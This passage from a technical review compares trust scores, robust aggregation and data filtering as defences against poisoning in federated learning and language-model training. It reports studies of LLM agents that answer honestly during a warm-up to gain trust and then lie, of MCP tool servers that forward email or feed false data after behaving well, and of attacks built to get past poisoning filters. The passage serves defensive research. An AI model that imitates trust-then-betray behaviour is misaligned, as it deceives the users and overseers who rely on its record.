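With 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, FLARE reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the intermittent attack, compared with 80.2% without the reputation decay. Removing the decay lowered accuracy by almost as much (6.6 points instead of 6.8) when the attackers only enlarged their updates, which weakens the evidence that remembering past behaviour made the difference. Replacing the gradual loss of influence with all-or-nothing exclusion lowered accuracy more, to 76.1%. It is also unclear what the decay does, because in the published pseudocode the server recomputes a client's score from the three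 measurements each time the client takes part, which overwrites the steps of 0.05 and 0.15.

FLARE did much worse against ALIE, an attack in which colluding clients keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Younesi and colleagues report 29.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the same digits appear elsewhere in the paper as the F1 score for detecting malicious clients, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Either number would mean that FLARE mostly failed, since a client's track record is of little use if the server can't tell which rounds were bad.

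### Language-model agents that earn trust and then lie

Trust scores can also determine how much AI agents influence one another. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) put four to eight language-model agents in a network, one of them malicious, and had them discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The malicious agent defended a wrong answer throughout.

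They describe the discussion with a model from the social sciences. In its simplest form, each honest agent's opinion settles at

$$x_i=(1-\psi)\,x_i^0+\psi\sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_i^0$ is the agent's initial opinion, $w_j$ is its trust in agent $j$, and $\psi$ measures how easily others sway it. The full model fitted the agents' actual opinions well for most of the language models tested. Take six agents who all talk to one another, with $\psi=0.8$. If each honest agent gives the attacker a fifth of its trust, the attacker determines 54% of the group's average final opinion. Cutting that trust to a twentieth reduces the attacker's share to 31%.

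In this model, lowering trust in a central agent has no effect if the other agents talk only to it, because each agent's weights must add up to 1 and a single neighbour always gets full weight. In the experiments, attackers at the centre changed initially correct answers to wrong ones in 65% of cases, compared with 33% when all agents were connected to each other and 24% when the attacker was at the edge.

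The system's owner defended against the attack by scoring agents on questions with known answers, using the answer each agent gave before hearing from the others. Each agent's score then appeared next to its messages, with an instruction to treat the scores as the main basis for deciding. One version set the scores from ten warm-up questions and froze them. Another started every agent at 0.5 and updated the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. A third used both the warm-up questions and the updates. The table shows the attack success rate, first for an attacker who lied from the start and then for one who answered the warm-up questions correctly.

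| Model | No scores | Frozen, lied from start | Random updates, lied from start | Frozen, honest in warm-up | Warm-up plus updates, honest in warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
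| Average | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Frozen scores worked best until the attacker gamed the warm-up. They then did far worse than no scores, probably because the agents had been told to follow whoever had the highest score. Later updates to the scores undid most of this harm, but they only brought the average attack success rate back to its level without trust scores, and three of the five models still did worse than they had with no scores.

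Abedini and colleagues describe the gamed warm-up as a worst case, since a real attacker might not know which questions count. The results still suggest skipping a warm-up that sources can recognise. Random updates from a neutral start gave sources no recognisable warm-up to game, but nobody tested them against an attacker who behaves well for the first few dozen questions.

### Tool servers that change after gaining trust

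In 2025, postmark-mcp, a software package that let AI agents send email, behaved properly through fifteen versions before an update made it secretly forward the messages it handled. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents call tools on outside servers. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to test agents with servers that answer honestly at first and then turn hostile.

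The study tested six language models on 360 newly created tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and software repositories. The attack succeeded in 69.5% of sessions in which the agent received a manipulated response, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. Attacks that supplied false data or left data out usually succeeded. Attempts to make the agent try to obtain secrets such as access keys mostly failed, and the most direct kind succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time.

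Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents believed the false data because the server had first been honest. Their results don't establish this, because they report no runs in which the server was hostile from the first call. The agents had no independent way to check the data, so they might have believed it even without the honest phase.

A defender can also use the honest phase as a baseline. The same team built SHIELD, a monitor that records a server's normal responses and blocks later ones that differ in structure, size or numerical range. It reduced the attack success rate to 42.7% and wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses. The success rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8% on web browsing, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% on repositories, where responses are large and varied. SHIELD also struggled when the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or project, because such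 responses look normal. An attacker who changes the data slowly enough could shift the baseline, a problem the team leaves to future work.

### Settings to choose

**Starting trust.** If newcomers start at 0.5, any source whose score has fallen below that gains by opening a new account. A lower start removes most of that incentive. If trust is $(g+1)/(g+b+10)$ after $g$ good rounds and $b$ bad ones, a newcomer starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.5 after eight good rounds and 0.7 after 20. Honest newcomers also have little influence, so a low start suits systems whose sources stay for a long time. Where most clients take part only once, the learner has to rely on what it can check in that round.

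**Rate of forgetting.** A forgetting factor of $\lambda$ gives the score a memory of about $1/(1-\lambda)$ rounds. A source with the maximum score falls below 0.5 after seven bad rounds with $\lambda=0.9$ and after 69 with $\lambda=0.99$. A shorter memory also makes the scores of honest sources less stable. If a source errs at random in 10% of rounds, its recency-weighted share of good rounds typically varies by seven percentage points with $\lambda=0.9$ and two with $\lambda=0.99$.

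Evidence about a source should fade only when that source contributes. If it fades with time, a bad source can regain trust by waiting. With $\lambda=0.9$, a long run of bad rounds lowers the score to 0.08, but 20 rounds of absence would then raise it to 0.31.

Some trusted source will eventually turn bad or have its account stolen, and a ceiling on each source's share of the weight limits the damage it can do before its trust score falls. If no source can have more than 2% of the weight, every update has a maximum size, and detection takes six rounds, a bad source can move the model by at most 12% of one full-sized update before it is detected. The ceiling should apply to the final weight rather than the trust score, because a source with a capped score can still get a large weight when most other sources have low scores.

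If each source has a single trust score, an attacker can earn trust on easy questions and use it to lie about something else. Abedini and colleagues raise the related case of an attacker who wants to influence only decisions that the warm-up questions don't cover. Keeping a separate score for each subject prevents this, but each score is then based on less evidence. A source with 20 good rounds spread evenly across ten subjects has only two in each, so it scores 0.75 in each subject instead of 0.95 overall. A builder can keep separate scores for the few subjects where a lie would do the most harm and use one general score for the rest.

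## Choosing between trust weights, robust aggregation and data sanitisation

Most of the trust scores described so far require some knowledge of the sources, such as reference data, a verified identity or a track record. A builder who has none of these can still use robust aggregation, which limits how far a few bad contributions can move the result, or data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training.

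### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose each source proposes one number. Three honest sources propose 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers each propose 10. The mean of the five is 4.6. The median, or middle value when sorted, is 1.1 and would still be 1.1 if the attackers had each proposed a million.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end leaves only 1.1, but dropping one leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 10, which average about 4.0. The builder therefore has to trim at least as many values at each end as there are attackers. For model updates, the server applies the median or the trimmed mean to each parameter separately.

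Krum compares whole updates. The builder assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ sources are malicious, and the server gives each update the score

$$k_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|u_i-u_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $u_i$. The server then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead.

Krum needs more sources than the median does. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review and benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, gives the condition as $n>2f+2$, which means at least seven sources if two are malicious. In the example with five sources, Krum compares each value with only one neighbour. Both attackers proposed 10, so the distance between their values is zero and Krum picks 10. If two more honest sources join and propose 1.0, Krum uses three neighbours. The values at 1.0 then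 score 0.01 and the attackers' values about 160, so Krum picks 1.0.

### Why these rules need an honest majority

If there are four attackers at 10 and only the original three honest sources, the median is 10. The trimmed mean is also 10 if the server drops three values at each end. Krum's condition no longer holds.

A more sophisticated rule that uses only the proposed numbers wouldn't help. If four honest sources had proposed 10 and three attackers had proposed 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the server would have received the same seven numbers. The rule would give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. To be right whenever the attackers are a minority, it has to follow the majority.

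Even a minority of attackers can shift the median. The two attackers moved it from 1.0 to 1.1, the highest honest value, which does little harm because the honest sources nearly agree. Honest updates to a neural network vary much more. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and the honest values for each parameter follow a bell curve. If the malicious clients all propose a value a quarter of a standard deviation above the honest average, about 24 of the 40 honest values are lower. The malicious values then rank 25th to 34th, so the median equals the malicious value.

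The attackers can do this for every parameter at once. With a million parameters that vary independently, the median ends up 250 standard deviations from the honest average. But a typical honest update is 1,000 standard deviations from that average, so the malicious updates look more normal than the honest ones, and Krum would choose one of them. ALIE, the attack that got past the FLARE reputation system, works this way.

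A shift of this size can also reverse the direction of learning. If the honest values for one parameter average +0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the median down by a quarter of a standard deviation gives −0.005. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attack called inner product manipulation exploits the fact that most robust rules guarantee only that the result is close to the honest average, not that it points in the same direction.

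Attackers can do more damage when honest clients' updates differ more from one another. *ByzFL* (2025), which describes software for testing robust aggregation rules, adds that the rules can discard unusual honest updates as outliers. It recommends first reducing the differences between updates, for instance by replacing each update with an average of its nearest neighbours before applying Multi-Krum.

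Zhang and colleagues describe a similar remedy called bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies Krum to the averages. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. Krum's condition allows 23 attackers among 50 clients, but only 11 when those clients are grouped in pairs, because Krum then has only 25 averages to work with.

### Replacing the majority with a reference

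Suppose the server instead has a reference value of 1.0, accepts only values within 0.3 of it and averages those. It then excludes all attackers who propose 10, however many there are. Attackers who know the rule will propose 1.3, which the server accepts, but four of them raise the average only to about 1.17. The median of the same seven values is 1.3.

| Rule | Two attackers at 10 | Four attackers at 10 | Four attackers at 1.3 |
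|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 6.1 | 1.17 |
| Median | 1.1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Mean of values within 0.3 of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 |

The accepted average can't go above 1.3, however many attackers join. The trust rule works without an honest majority as long as the reference is accurate. If the reference were 10 because its data were poisoned or out of date, the server would exclude every honest source, and a single attacker could determine the result. The median would still be correct to within 0.1 with two attackers out of five. The builder therefore has to judge whether the honest majority or the reference is more likely to fail.

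A server can also combine trust scores with a median by using the weighted median, which is the value with half of the total weight on either side. Suppose the server has used earlier evidence to give each honest source a weight of 1 and each attacker a weight of 0.1. With four attackers at 10, the weighted average is 2.06, but the weighted median is 1.0. The attackers would need more than 30 accounts to control the median. This method requires honest sources to hold most of the total weight, so it still works when most sources are malicious, as long as the scores are roughly right.

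### What an honest majority of sources makes possible

The same choice between relying on a majority and relying on a reference arises when sources send data instead of updates. Konstantinov and Lampert's method, described earlier, compares each source with reference data using the discrepancy, which is the largest gap between any predictor's error rates on the two datasets. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for reference data by comparing the sources with one another. The learner keeps each source that has a small discrepancy with at least half of the others, then trains on all the data from the sources it kept.

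If fewer than half the sources are corrupt, every trusted source must resemble at least one honest source. A corrupt source can still pass the test, but only with data that would hardly change the result of training. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, given enough data from each source, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the best available predictor. This holds even if the attacker knows all the data and the learning algorithm and can change the corrupt sources' data in any way.

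Konstantinov and colleagues cite a classic result about an attacker who alters each example in a single dataset with probability $\alpha$. Without source labels, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, however much data there is, so if 10% of the examples are altered, the limit is about 11%. They also prove that merging the data from all sources loses the advantage of having source labels. If a fifth of the sources are corrupt, a learner that merges the data can have a more than 5% chance of an error above 3%, even when a perfect predictor exists.

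In many common settings, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error of their method exceeds the best possible error by about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m},$$

where $k$ is the number of honest sources, $m$ the number of examples from each source and $\alpha$ the corrupt share of the sources. With $\alpha=0.2$, the formula gives:

| Sources | Examples from each | Total examples | Value |
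|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0175 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.0055 |

Getting ten times as much data from each source helps more than finding ten times as many sources, because extra sources reduce only the first term. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that if the corrupt share stays fixed, no learner can reduce the extra error to zero just by adding sources. For a builder with a limited budget, a few sources with long records are therefore better than many with short ones. An honest source with 1,000 examples also gains by joining. Its value falls from 0.0316 alone to 0.0175 when it shares data with nine others, two of them corrupt.

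These results assume that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, but phone users with different habits don't. They also don't account for the time needed to compute the discrepancies. An attacker who can open accounts freely can make more than half the sources corrupt.

### Filtering individual examples

Data sanitisation usually means looking for outliers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters for classifiers. Each gives every example an anomaly score and discards the highest-scoring ones, such as the top 5% of each class. The scores measure:

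- the distance from the average of the example's class;
- the distance from that average along the line that joins the averages of the two classes, which ignores differences irrelevant to the task;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example;
- how much of the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

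Spectral signatures is a method for detecting backdoors. The learner trains a network, records its internal values for every example in a class and subtracts their average. It finds the direction in which these values vary most. Examples with the same trigger tend to lie far along that direction, so the learner removes the most extreme ones and trains again. The fourth filter in the list instead removes examples that stick out from the main directions. According to Zhang and colleagues, a defence called DnC applies the idea behind spectral signatures to model updates. It scores each update along the direction of greatest variation and drops the highest-scoring ones.

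Rejection on negative impact (RONI) trains a model with and without an example and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy on trusted data. This takes at least one training run per example, and one example in a large dataset may change the accuracy too little to measure. RONI also misses a backdoor that leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

A system that learns continuously can use its current model as the filter. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) rejected any example if the model gave its label a probability below 0.1. Their attack, meant to make a classifier of handwritten digits confuse 6s and 9s, raised that error from 12% to 25%. The filter prevented all of the increase, but the attacker hadn't designed the poison to get past it.

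Such a filter can also reject new facts. If the spam filter from the first section assigns a high probability that mail containing "invoice attached" is legitimate, it will reject the first honest reports of fake invoices. A high threshold keeps out more poison but makes the model slower to adapt to real changes.

Collinge and colleagues therefore also tried combining a fast-learning and a slow-learning classifier, weighted by how well each did on 200 clean examples. The fast classifier's weight started at 92%, fell to 8% during an attack that poisoned 17% of the data, and recovered afterwards. This method applies trust weighting to models instead of sources, and it too needs reference data.

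### How attackers got past the filters

Koh and colleagues showed that the five filters stopped existing attacks, whose designers had mostly not considered defences. They then designed three attacks that took the filters into account. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attacks worked partly because poisoned examples were placed close together. A nearest-neighbour filter will accept an example far from all honest data if several other poisoned examples are near it. To get past the filter that checks how well a model fits each example, the researchers chose a bad model in advance and then looked for examples that it would fit well. Training then produced something close to that model, so the poisoned examples no longer stood out. For the other filters, they searched for the most harmful examples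 that would still pass.

These are worst-case results, because the attacker knew the training data, the test data and the defence. The models were all linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues also considered only automatic filters, and a person might have spotted some of the poisoned examples. But the results show that a filter designed for accidental errors can fail when an attacker coordinates the errors.

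Koh and colleagues concluded that researchers should test each defence against attacks designed to beat it, but many still don't. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that about 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels.

### Training on separate parts and voting

Some defences work without recognising poisoned examples. Suppose the learner divides its data into 51 parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. If the vote on some question is 40 to 11, then 14 poisoned examples can shift it to 26 to 25 at most, so the answer stays the same whatever those examples contain.

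The guarantee covers only small attacks. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, 14 poisoned examples are about 0.03%, whereas Koh and colleagues poisoned 3%, enough to reach all 51 parts. A learner with source labels can get a better guarantee by putting everything from one source into the same part. The 40-to-11 vote then withstands any 14 malicious sources, however many examples they send. The builder still has to limit how many accounts an attacker can open, because 15 accounts in different parts could change the answer.

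Accuracy falls because each model learns from about a fiftieth of the data. All 51 models also have to run whenever the system answers a question.

Khan and colleagues describe a federated version called Ensemble FL, which combines models from every possible group of $k$ clients and takes the most common prediction. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, 51% of all groups of three contain no attacker, so the vote is safe if the models from clean groups agree. The share falls to 49% with 21 malicious clients, and to 32% with 20 malicious clients and groups of five. Small groups are therefore more secure, but each model learns from very little data. There are also 161,700 possible groups of three among 100 clients, so a real system would have to use a sample of them.

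### Filtering by provenance

Provenance is the record of where data came from and how they changed. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues used it to turn RONI into a method for judging sources. The learner groups the data by device, account or some other mark that an attacker can't forge. It trains a model with and without each group, and discards the group if leaving it out improves the model's performance on trusted data.

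The harm from a whole group is easier to measure than the harm from one example, and testing every group takes far fewer training runs. In one experiment, 1,000 examples came from twelve devices, so the learner had to test only twelve groups. In effect, every source gets a trust score of 0 or 1. The choice of grouping also matters, because if an attacker exploits a flaw in one version of a device's software, grouping by version puts all the affected devices in one group.

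A second version of the method needs no trusted data. The learner splits each group's examples between training and evaluation, then tests a group by removing its examples from both sets. Removing them only from the training data can make a better model score worse, because the attacker's false labels remain in the evaluation data. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this by adding 30 poisoned examples to 200 honest ones. When they removed the poison only from the training data, the model's decision boundary moved close to the correct place, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. When they removed it from both sets, accuracy rose to 93%, so the method correctly identified the source as bad.

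They tested the version with trusted data on artificial data and compared it with an improved form of RONI. With 70 examples per device, the resulting models had these accuracies:

| Compromised devices | No defence | RONI | Provenance | Perfect removal of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
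| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 92.6% |

Filtering by provenance helped most when 30% to 50% of the devices were compromised. At 10% it was barely better than no defence, and wrongly discarding an honest device loses all its data. In a separate test with 100 examples per device, neither method helped once half the devices were compromised. In the experiment with two of twelve devices compromised, provenance filtering needed at least 120 trusted examples to improve on no defence and about 280 to come close to perfect removal.

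The compromised devices in these tests sent only poison, which made them easier to identify than a source that mixes poison with good data. Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that sources act independently and left collusion for future work. If two devices send the same poison and either one is enough to spoil the model, removing one leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the learner keeps both. The researchers suggest a variant that should do better when much of the data is poisoned, but they didn't test it. It would start with a model trained only on trusted data and add one source at a time, so other bad sources couldn't hide the damage it did.

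### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues list the conditions that 17 federated defences need. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum assume that clients have similar amounts of similar data. FLTrust, which scores updates by their similarity to one computed from reference data, is the only defence listed without a limit on the number of attackers. They list a limit of about half for FoolsGold, although it withstood a far higher proportion of attackers in its designers' own test. Zhang and colleagues judge that robust statistics cope well with noise but miss more sophisticated attacks, while outlier detection becomes weaker when the attacker's changes are small.

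*XFED*, from April 2026, provides a broad experimental comparison. Each compromised client works alone, using only information on its own device, and doesn't know which defence the server uses. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's images of everyday objects. A fifth of the clients were malicious and used the stronger of the attack's two versions.

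| Method | Digits, no attack | Loss | CIFAR-10, no attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0% | 81.4 | 86.5% | 76.5 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 82.4% | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 80.4% | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 81.6% | 21.9 |
| FoolsGold | 94.8% | 36.1 | 85.2% | 53.6 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 84.3% | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 80.2% | 8.8 |

FLTrust also did best overall on the other datasets. Its worst result was a loss of 12 points, under one of the older attacks in the comparison. FLAME, which groups updates by direction and removes the unusual ones, did little better than plain averaging on either task in the table. FoolsGold did badly with few attackers, better with more, and badly again with many.

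The attack's designers ran this comparison, so they had an interest in making the attack look strong, but no obvious reason to favour FLTrust. A more serious limitation is that they tested no attack designed specifically against FLTrust. The one attack that uses knowledge of the server's rule was tested only against plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

The results also depend on good reference data. On a task of classifying customers by their purchases, the researchers increased the share of reference examples that came from a single class. FLTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the loss under attack rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points. Subtracting the losses gives the accuracy under attack:

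| Share of reference data from one class | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust's accuracy under attack | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 43.1% |

Multi-Krum, which uses no reference data, reached 57.1% on the same task under the same attack. FLTrust therefore loses its advantage over Multi-Krum when slightly more than half of the reference examples come from one class.

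*XFED* recommends FLTrust where a small trusted dataset is available, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious. The second recommendation is weaker for systems that pick a small random sample of clients each round. In a test with 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious and 100 chosen per round, Multi-Krum lost 40 points on the purchase data and FLTrust lost 3. The number of attackers in the sample varies from round to round, so it will sometimes exceed the fixed maximum that rules like Multi-Krum assume.

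Attackers who don't coordinate also weaken the case for relying on identity checks. The researchers imagine malware that infects the phones of real users, who could pass any identity check. The infected phones needn't send identical updates. Limits on fake accounts wouldn't reduce the weight of these clients, so the server would have to judge their updates.

Infecting a fifth of the clients is hard in a large system, though. With a million users, it means infecting 200,000 devices. Khan and colleagues tested an attack using data from 342,477 users of the programming website Stack Overflow, with 50 clients taking part per round and a low share of malicious clients. The attack had no effect even on plain averaging. But in a system with a dozen hospitals, two compromised members would be 17% of the total.

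### Combining the methods

A builder who can collect sound reference data should start with trust weights based on that data, because they were the only weights in the comparison that worked consistently against attacks by a fifth of the clients. These weights also need limits on the size of each update and on the total weight of related accounts. Without reference data, Multi-Krum or the median is the safer choice, provided most sources are honest and their data are fairly similar.

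Taking the median after a trust filter further limits the attackers who get through if they are a minority, but lets them determine the result if they are a majority. In the example with four attackers at 1.3, the average of the accepted values was 1.17 and the median was 1.3. A weighted median avoids this problem if the attackers have low trust scores.

Outlier filters are worth running before training because they take little compute and stop attackers who haven't prepared for them. They can also remove poison from a source that is otherwise good, which a trust score can't do. The builder should check which clean examples they remove, since rare examples are outliers too.

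| Method | What it assumes | What it stops | How it fails | What it costs | What it combines well with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | An honest majority with similar data | Extreme values from a minority | Attackers stay within the honest spread, or outnumber honest sources | Little computation; some accuracy when honest data vary | Trust scores, as a weighted median |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | More than $2f+2$ sources for $f$ attackers | Updates far from the rest | Honest updates vary more than malicious ones | A comparison of every pair of updates; Krum uses only one | Averaging similar updates first; FoolsGold |
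| Trust weights from reference data | Clean, current and balanced reference data | General damage, sometimes even from a majority | The reference data are biased, outdated or poisoned | Collecting and renewing the data; one extra training run per round | Limits on update size and on each identity's weight |
| Outlier filters | Poison looks unusual | Crude poison | Attackers make poisoned examples look normal together | Little computation; the loss of some rare honest examples | Any method that judges sources |
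| RONI | Trusted data; measurable harm from single examples | Examples that clearly lower accuracy | Many examples share the harm, or the poison is a backdoor | At least one training run per example | Provenance, to test only examples from doubtful sources |
| Provenance filtering | Source labels that attackers can't forge | Sources that lower accuracy | Several sources send the same poison, or a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged | About one training run per source; a rejected source's good data | Outlier filters on the accepted sources |
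| Separate parts and a vote | Poison reaches fewer parts than the winning margin allows | Any kind of poison within that margin | Attackers reach many parts | Many models, each trained on less data | Identity limits, with each source in only one part |

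## Teaching language models to learn more from reliable sources

In every method described so far, a person or a program computes trust scores and applies them. This is difficult in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, because the text comes from a vast number of websites and most supply too few pages to judge. A developer could instead label each text with its source and hope the model learns which labels go with reliable text. If it did, it would learn less from unreliable sources without anyone having to set trust scores.

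### Random tags as source labels

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether language models can learn more from reliable sources. They fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where xyz is an alias for Cleopatra and qwerty is a tag representing the source. One tag marked a reliable source and another an unreliable one. The aliases and tags were random strings, so the model couldn't have learned their meanings before fine-tuning.

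Training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions with both tags and, as separate texts, on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person it named. If it had the unreliable tag, they never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions.

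The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. This time the definitions with the unreliable tag were as correct as the others, so any difference in the answers had to come from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage.

The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. The dataset had six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on topics such as occupation and nationality. About a quarter of these people had no definition and served as a comparison. The first stage had 1,000 people for each tag and the second had 320. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people.

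The model answered slightly but consistently better when the definition had the reliable tag. Its training error was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict both about equally well but made more use of those tagged as reliable. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, because that stage contained no questions. The first stage had changed how the model learned in the second, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only ordinary training. They call this effect implicit meta-learning.

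They also found what the effect depends on:

- **Model size.** Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. The task requires knowing, for instance, that Socrates didn't live in the UK, so larger models may do better because they know more facts.
- **Tag reliability.** When each tag's definitions were right half the time, the tag made no difference. The gap widened as the tags became more informative.
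- **Word order.** The effect was clear only when the person's name came last. When the tag followed the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions about who the alias was, and it was weak on the others. A source label should therefore probably go before the text.
- **Batch size**, the number of examples in each training step. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it practically vanished when each step used the whole dataset. The model's answers got worse in general, though, which makes the cause hard to identify.

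In the experiment on tag reliability, when 95% of the reliable tag's definitions were true, its false definitions still influenced the model more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. This is worrying because a source could be right 95% of the time and lie the rest of the time, much as in an on-off attack.

Some second-stage definitions had a third tag, which the model had never seen. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unseen tag than with the reliable one. If tags worked like trust scores, the unseen tag should have come out between the other two, and the researchers say they can't explain why it didn't. The reliable tag did better than the unseen one when they trained on the data from both stages at once. If pretraining behaved like the two-stage version, an attacker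 would do better to register a new website than to build up a good record on an old one.

### How training could create a trust weight

One possible explanation uses gradients. The gradient of a text is the direction in parameter space in which the model's error on that text rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If $g_d$ is the gradient of a definition, $g_q$ the gradient of a related question and $\eta$ the step size, one training step on the definition changes the error on the question by about

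$$\Delta L_q\approx-\eta\; g_d\cdot g_q.$$

Learning the definition also improves the answer when the two gradients point the same way, but hardly changes it when they are at right angles. The product $g_d\cdot g_q$ therefore acts like an implicit trust weight. FLTrust similarly scores a client by the cosine between two updates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients were more closely aligned for the reliable tag after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. It is still unclear whether this alignment causes the effect.

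The model might instead store each fact with its source and check the source when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal values which tag an alias's definition had carried. The classifier failed with the standard word order, so the model probably doesn't look up the source. If so, when a source turns out to be dishonest after training, the developer may not be able to find what the model learned from it and would then have to retrain the model without it.

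Implicit meta-learning also has the weakness of all methods based on agreement. A tag counted as reliable because its definitions matched other texts in the training data, whether or not those texts were true. An attacker who wrote both the definitions and the matching answers could make his own tag count as reliable, just as the colluding sources in the table of claims raised one another's scores. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories could poison a model because they seem to support one another. They also list their use of only toy datasets as a limitation.

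An experiment on a larger model gives some evidence that earlier training affects later learning. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of a fictitious chatbot that answers with words beginning with vowels. They then fine-tuned it on example answers with more and more of these words. It adopted this style more strongly than a copy that hadn't been trained on the descriptions. But the experiment didn't compare reliable and unreliable sources.

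### Web addresses in pretraining

Real web text already comes with a source label, its web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo, which puts the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The model can read the label but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of pretraining leaves the labels out so that the model also works without them.

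A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. Ordinary training on the same amount of data gave 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo cut the data needed by a third. MeCo also did slightly better than filtering out the lowest-quality documents, which gave 56.0%. Average scores improved for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three datasets, although the researchers ran each experiment only once.

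Other researchers have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on both labelled and unlabelled documents throughout. When the labels were full web addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Labels for quality or topic didn't help, and adding a quality label to the address cancelled the gain. They couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

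*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same setup with more kinds of label, and found that labels for quality and topic worked if they were detailed enough. The table shows the average score on nine tests after 100 billion tokens.

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9% |
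| Quality score, about 25 levels | 47.3% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed categories | 46.7% |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

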